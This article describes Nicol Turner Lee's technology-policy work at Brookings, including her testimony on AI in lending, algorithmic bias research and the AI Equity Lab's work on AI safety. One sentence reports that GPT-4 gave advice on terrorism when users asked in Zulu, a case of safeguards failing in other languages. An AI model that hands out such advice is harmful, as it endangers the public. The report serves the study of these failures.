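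The change in subject partly reflects what Congress wanted to hear about after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Turner Lee had already listed AI and machine learning among her research topics at her first hearing in 2021, so the change was more in emphasis than in interests. Her official Brookings biography from September 2025, *Nicol Turner Lee, Ph.D*, still puts broadband and the digital divide ahead of AI.

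### AI and lending, September 2025

Turner Lee testified on two consecutive days in September 2025. In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), from the first hearing, she asked Congress for ethical standards in AI design, a workforce ready to use the technology, and monitoring of risks that nobody yet understands. She also urged lawmakers not to discourage states from protecting consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025). States had enacted more than 100 AI measures that year, and she pointed out that both Republican and Democratic attorneys general were applying existing laws to AI companies.

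In the next day's testimony on finance, *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, Turner Lee (2025) explained how a lender's software can treat racial groups differently even if applicants are never asked their race. An applicant's name or address may indirectly indicate race. Lenders can also use details that predict financial behavior, such as an applicant's device type, their email provider, or whether they capitalize their name.

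Almost 50 million American adults have too little credit history for common scoring models. Black consumers are twice as likely as white consumers to have no score or a subprime one, and Hispanic consumers are 1.5 times as likely. These figures are good evidence that lending software learns from unequal records, but they do not measure whether it makes the gap larger or smaller than human loan officers would. Turner Lee acknowledged that people are biased too. She also cited a student loan company's $2.5 million settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general, though a settlement is weaker evidence than a court ruling. The attorney general had alleged that the company failed to guard against unfair results for Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants.

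She made five recommendations:

1. Enforce existing lending and discrimination laws, and give agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enough money to do it.
2. Require companies to tell consumers when they use AI in financial decisions, even if a person makes the final one, and to explain the result.
3. Train models on representative data and check them for fairness before use.
4. Keep people in control of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.
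5. Fund AI and financial literacy programs, together with basic computer training and internet access.

Turner Lee was cautious about "sandboxes," which exempt companies from some rules while they test new products. She would accept them only with disclosure and continuous monitoring.

The fifth recommendation was about internet access, her old subject. People without home broadband may have to bank on a public computer, where they could expose personal information, and people with few digital skills are easier to defraud. In 2022, she had told senators that the Digital Equity Act, with $2.75 billion for digital inclusion, was the most likely source of money for local training. By September 2025, the federal government had withdrawn the program, and she told the House subcommittee that the act's "recent elimination" was a setback, especially for rural residents, older people and people with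 disabilities.

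## The AI Equity Lab and the center's wider output

While West still ran CTI, Turner Lee was writing there about biased algorithms. Her most detailed work on the subject from those years is Brookings' *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, which she wrote in 2019 with Paul Resnick, an information scientist at the University of Michigan, and Genie Barton of the Better Business Bureau's Institute for Marketplace Trust. CTI hosted a panel on the paper on May 22 that year, more than a year before the handover, according to the University of Michigan's *New research on best practices and policies to reduce consumer harms* (2019).

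### A risk score and two tests of fairness

Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton describe several systems that treated groups unequally. Amazon, for example, trained a recruiting program on ten years of resumes, mostly from men, and the program marked down resumes containing the word "women's." Their hardest case is COMPAS, software that judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses arrest records, demographic details and other data to score how likely the defendant is to commit another crime.

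The news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants who were equally likely to reoffend. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that among defendants with the same high score, Black and white people reoffended at almost the same rate.

Both statements can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. The software labels 60 people in the first group high-risk, and 40 of them reoffend. It labels 15 people in the second group high-risk, and 10 of them reoffend. In each group, two-thirds of the people labeled high-risk reoffend, so the software passes Northpointe's test. But it also labels high-risk 20 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend, or 40 percent, compared with 5 of 80 in the second group, or about 6 percent, so it fails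 ProPublica's test badly.

When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can make every kind of error equally common in both. Someone has to decide which errors matter most. The rates themselves are also questionable, because police record more crime in neighborhoods they patrol more heavily.

Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton conclude that fairness is a human judgment and that software like COMPAS should not replace a judge's discretion. They do not settle which error rate a court should equalize, which is the question a judge or legislator would most need answered.

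Under their practical proposals, a company would fill out a "bias impact statement" before building a system, answering questions such as whom the system will affect and how the company will test it. Companies would also audit their systems regularly, preferably with outside help. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reviewers found in 2017 that child welfare software had different error rates for different racial groups, and the county took this into account when it rebuilt the software.

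The impact statements and audits would be voluntary. Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton also wanted Congress to update civil rights laws for online decisions, allow regulatory sandboxes, and protect companies that collect data on race to detect bias. By 2025, Turner Lee was asking Congress to make companies disclose their use of AI and was warier of sandboxes.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were all general donors to Brookings at the time, and Resnick was a consultant to Facebook. Four Facebook employees took part in the roundtables behind the paper. Despite the donations, the paper includes cases of bias involving four of the five companies. Voluntary rules would still have suited these companies better than binding ones.

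### The AI Equity Lab

The AI Equity Lab is the clearest example of something Turner Lee built as director. Brookings says it launched in 2023, though it can barely have existed then. Turner Lee said in December 2024 that she had sketched the idea on a napkin the previous December (Brookings, *Why an Equity Lens Is Critical*, transcript, 2024). The public introduction followed on February 29, 2024.

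The Lab's stated purpose is to promote inclusive and nondiscriminatory AI in the United States and the Global South, a loose term for poorer countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. It is a forum for experts. Brookings lists its activities as workshops, publishing, and promoting specialists whom officials and journalists overlook. Turner Lee leads it with Renée Cummings, a data science professor at the University of Virginia and a nonresident senior fellow at CTI. Chinasa Okolo ran its international work while she was a CTI fellow but has since left Brookings.

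Turner Lee started the AI Equity Lab partly for personal reasons. She recalled testifying or serving on commissions at least nine times in one year and thinking that she could not be the only person doing this work. She also wanted people with practical experience, such as teachers and advocates for former prisoners, to meet the engineers who design AI systems.

Brookings' *Introducing the AI Equity Lab and the path toward more inclusive tech* (2024) set out a plan to gather experts within a few months on criminal justice, education, employment, health care, housing and voting rights. By that December, the Lab reported work on education, health care, criminal justice and journalism, a subject not in the original plan. Turner Lee listed criminal justice among the subjects covered but also said the Lab was only getting ready to start on it. Her list of completed meetings did not include housing,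 employment or voting rights.

*Why an equity lens is critical* (Currier, 2024) quotes Brookings' announcement that the Lab had engaged more than 60 experts. At the event, Turner Lee put the number at more than 100 and said that about 70 people had attended a single education workshop. The lower number may count only the more prominent participants. Both figures measure attendance and do not show whether anyone changed a policy or an AI system as a result.

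In the health care group, for example, Michael Crawford of Howard University led four sessions with more than 20 people, including some from drug companies, insurers, community clinics and a large technology firm. They discussed how AI affects unequal care, then regulation, then infrastructure, including affordable devices and data plans, and finally who else should be involved.

In the journalism group, Courtney Radsch, a nonresident fellow at CTI, explained that AI companies train their models heavily on news articles, mostly from large American outlets. Black newspapers and news in languages other than English make up a much smaller part of the data. Participants discussed whether Black newspapers could pool their archives in a form that AI systems could use. But Radsch pointed out that better representation requires collecting more data, which communities that have been heavily watched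 may not want. She also objected that AI companies were taking journalists' work without paying for it. Turner Lee said the group did not reach a consensus.

She promised white papers on journalism, health care and education within about two weeks, but it is unclear whether all three came out. The other major plan was the "Hidden Figures Repository," a public directory of overlooked AI experts. Turner Lee compared them to Katherine Johnson, the Black NASA mathematician who became widely known only in old age, through the book and film *Hidden Figures*. Brookings announced the directory in February 2024 and was still describing it as a future project in June 2026.

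Turner Lee also brought in researchers, including Sorelle Friedler, who works on automated decisions about government benefits, and Raj Korpan, a roboticist at Hunter College who studies how AI systems handle identity.

### AI safety and the global majority

The Lab's most substantial published work is a series on AI safety for the "global majority," a collective term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania. In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) introduced six contributors writing on five regions. She argued that Western institutions decide what counts as safe AI and test models mostly on Western knowledge. A model's score on the American bar exam, for instance, gives little idea of how it will perform in Nigeria or Thailand. She wanted researchers to add tests such as West African school-leaving exams and Thailand's medical licensing exam.

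One contributor, Grace Chege of the African research program ILINA, concluded in Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* that sharing AI models would only partly enable African researchers to take part in safety work. Companies decide which models to share and can change their minds, and even a free model requires expensive computers. In a survey of African data scientists, 1 percent had specialized AI chips on site and 4 percent paid to use them online, while the rest used ordinary laptops or limited free services. One Nvidia A100 chip cost the equivalent of 75 percent of Kenya's annual GDP per person.

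Chege recommended that African researchers pool their computers and specialize in testing models in African languages, so that companies would have a reason to give them access. Her evidence on cost is strong, but the bargaining strategy is less certain because she gives no example of a company that has offered access on those terms.

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) proposed that a joint African AI council appoint a temporary group of safety experts at once, then a permanent task force to test AI systems for the whole region. African governments had just endorsed the council, whose main interest was economic growth. Wiaterek and colleagues argued that a shared body would be quicker and cheaper than dozens of national ones, which some countries would need two years or more to build. They cited evidence that AI models make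 more false claims in African languages and that GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism when users asked in Zulu.

This case for regional testing is persuasive because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Zulu. Wiaterek and colleagues say less about who would pay for the task force or why AI companies would cooperate with it.

The contributors did not agree on what AI safety should cover. In February, Okolo complained that debates about safety focused too much on speculative existential threats. In May, she and her coauthors warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction before it delivered its benefits. In *AI infrastructure's environmental costs clash with Pacific Island nations' needs*, Kereopa-Yorke (2025) dismissed efforts to control a hypothetical superintelligence and argued that energy and water use were the real danger. He wanted Māori and Aboriginal ideas of guardianship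 to govern data and technology. Most of his figures on data centers come from Australia, so they do not measure the harm to the islands.

Turner Lee's testimony focuses mostly on which Americans the rules protect. The series extended the center's work on equity well beyond American civil rights, to the question of which countries get to set those rules. It continued after its launch month with an online event on Southeast Asia in August 2025, according to Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority*. The Lab has also published other work, including an item Brookings lists from February 17, 2026, by Turner Lee and three coauthors.

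Brookings does not name a dedicated funder in its introduction to the Lab or its description of the project. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI and labor initiative* (2025) records a $400,000 grant to Brookings, but for work on AI and employment. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the Lab, so the accounts of its results come from Brookings and participants.

### What the center published in 2026

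Counting the center's publications is one way to test whether the rest of the center followed Turner Lee. Brookings' listings for CTI and *TechTank* yield 26 separate items from three periods of 2026: March 31 to April 8, June 9 to 17, and September 3 to November 23. The table sorts the 17 items with known titles by subject.

| Subject of the title | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance and risk | 7 | National AI policy; how countries evaluate AI models |
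| AI products and their users | 3 | Advertising on ChatGPT; teenagers' use of AI |
| Other technology policy | 5 | Hospital cybersecurity; the FCC; the Artemis II space mission |
| Race or equity | 2 | Limits on screen time in schools |
| Total | 17 | |

The two titles on race or equity cover the same issue and appeared within a week of each other. Brookings' *TechTank* lists a commentary by Ashley Stewart on the "equity blind spot" in schools' screen-time policies, then a podcast in which Turner Lee, Stewart and two other guests discuss how bans affect students of color. Even if all nine items without known titles were about equity, the topic would account for 11 of the 26 items, less than half.

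The article on student surveillance counts here as other technology policy, but it might also discuss which students schools watch most closely. The sample is small, leaves out much of the year, and gives a podcast the same weight as a long article. There is no comparable sample from West's years as director, so this one can show the center's mix of subjects in 2026 but not how much that mix has changed.

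Turner Lee and Tom Wheeler are each named on six of the 26 items, West on five, Mark MacCarthy on three, and Cameron Kerry and John Villasenor on two each. Some items have several authors, so these counts overlap. Three of Turner Lee's six are podcast episodes.

Wheeler is the best example of a colleague with his own agenda. He chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules, whose legal basis Turner Lee opposed. He now writes mostly about how government should regulate technology companies. In March 2026, he and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, called the national AI policy framework "empty," according to Brookings' *TechTank*. In October, he argued that a "morally binding" AI pact backed by President Trump was not enough. He also criticized the FCC under Trump.

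MacCarthy, a nonresident senior fellow, also writes about regulation. Brookings notes his op-ed calling for more legal measures in the development of AI. Kerry, a former acting secretary of commerce, works on international governance. In October, he and four coauthors compared how countries evaluate AI models. Villasenor is a professor of engineering and law at UCLA. All three already had their subjects when Turner Lee became director.

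The scholars sometimes work on the same question. On September 23, 2026, Turner Lee, West, Wheeler, MacCarthy, Kerry and Villasenor were among 19 contributors to an article on whether AI threatens human existence and whether regulation could prevent it. West, Wheeler and William Galston had discussed the same subject on the podcast the day before. At the time, AI companies were working on a joint standards body, and protesters had gathered in London to demand a pause in AI development. The center's subjects that month probably reflected the news more than the director's interests.

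### The other AI program at Brookings

Brookings also works on AI outside CTI. Elham Tabassi directs the institution-wide Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, and previously led work on AI risk at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. She was in the post by April 2026, when she opened an event on Stanford University's annual survey of AI data, according to Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026).

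The two programs overlap. One of the initiative's areas, *Tech and Governance*, is close to CTI's subject. Tabassi coauthored the comparison of how countries evaluate AI with Kerry and others, and contributed to the September article on existential risk. But Turner Lee does not set the initiative's strategy, so a change in Brookings' work on AI since 2020 may have nothing to do with who directs CTI.
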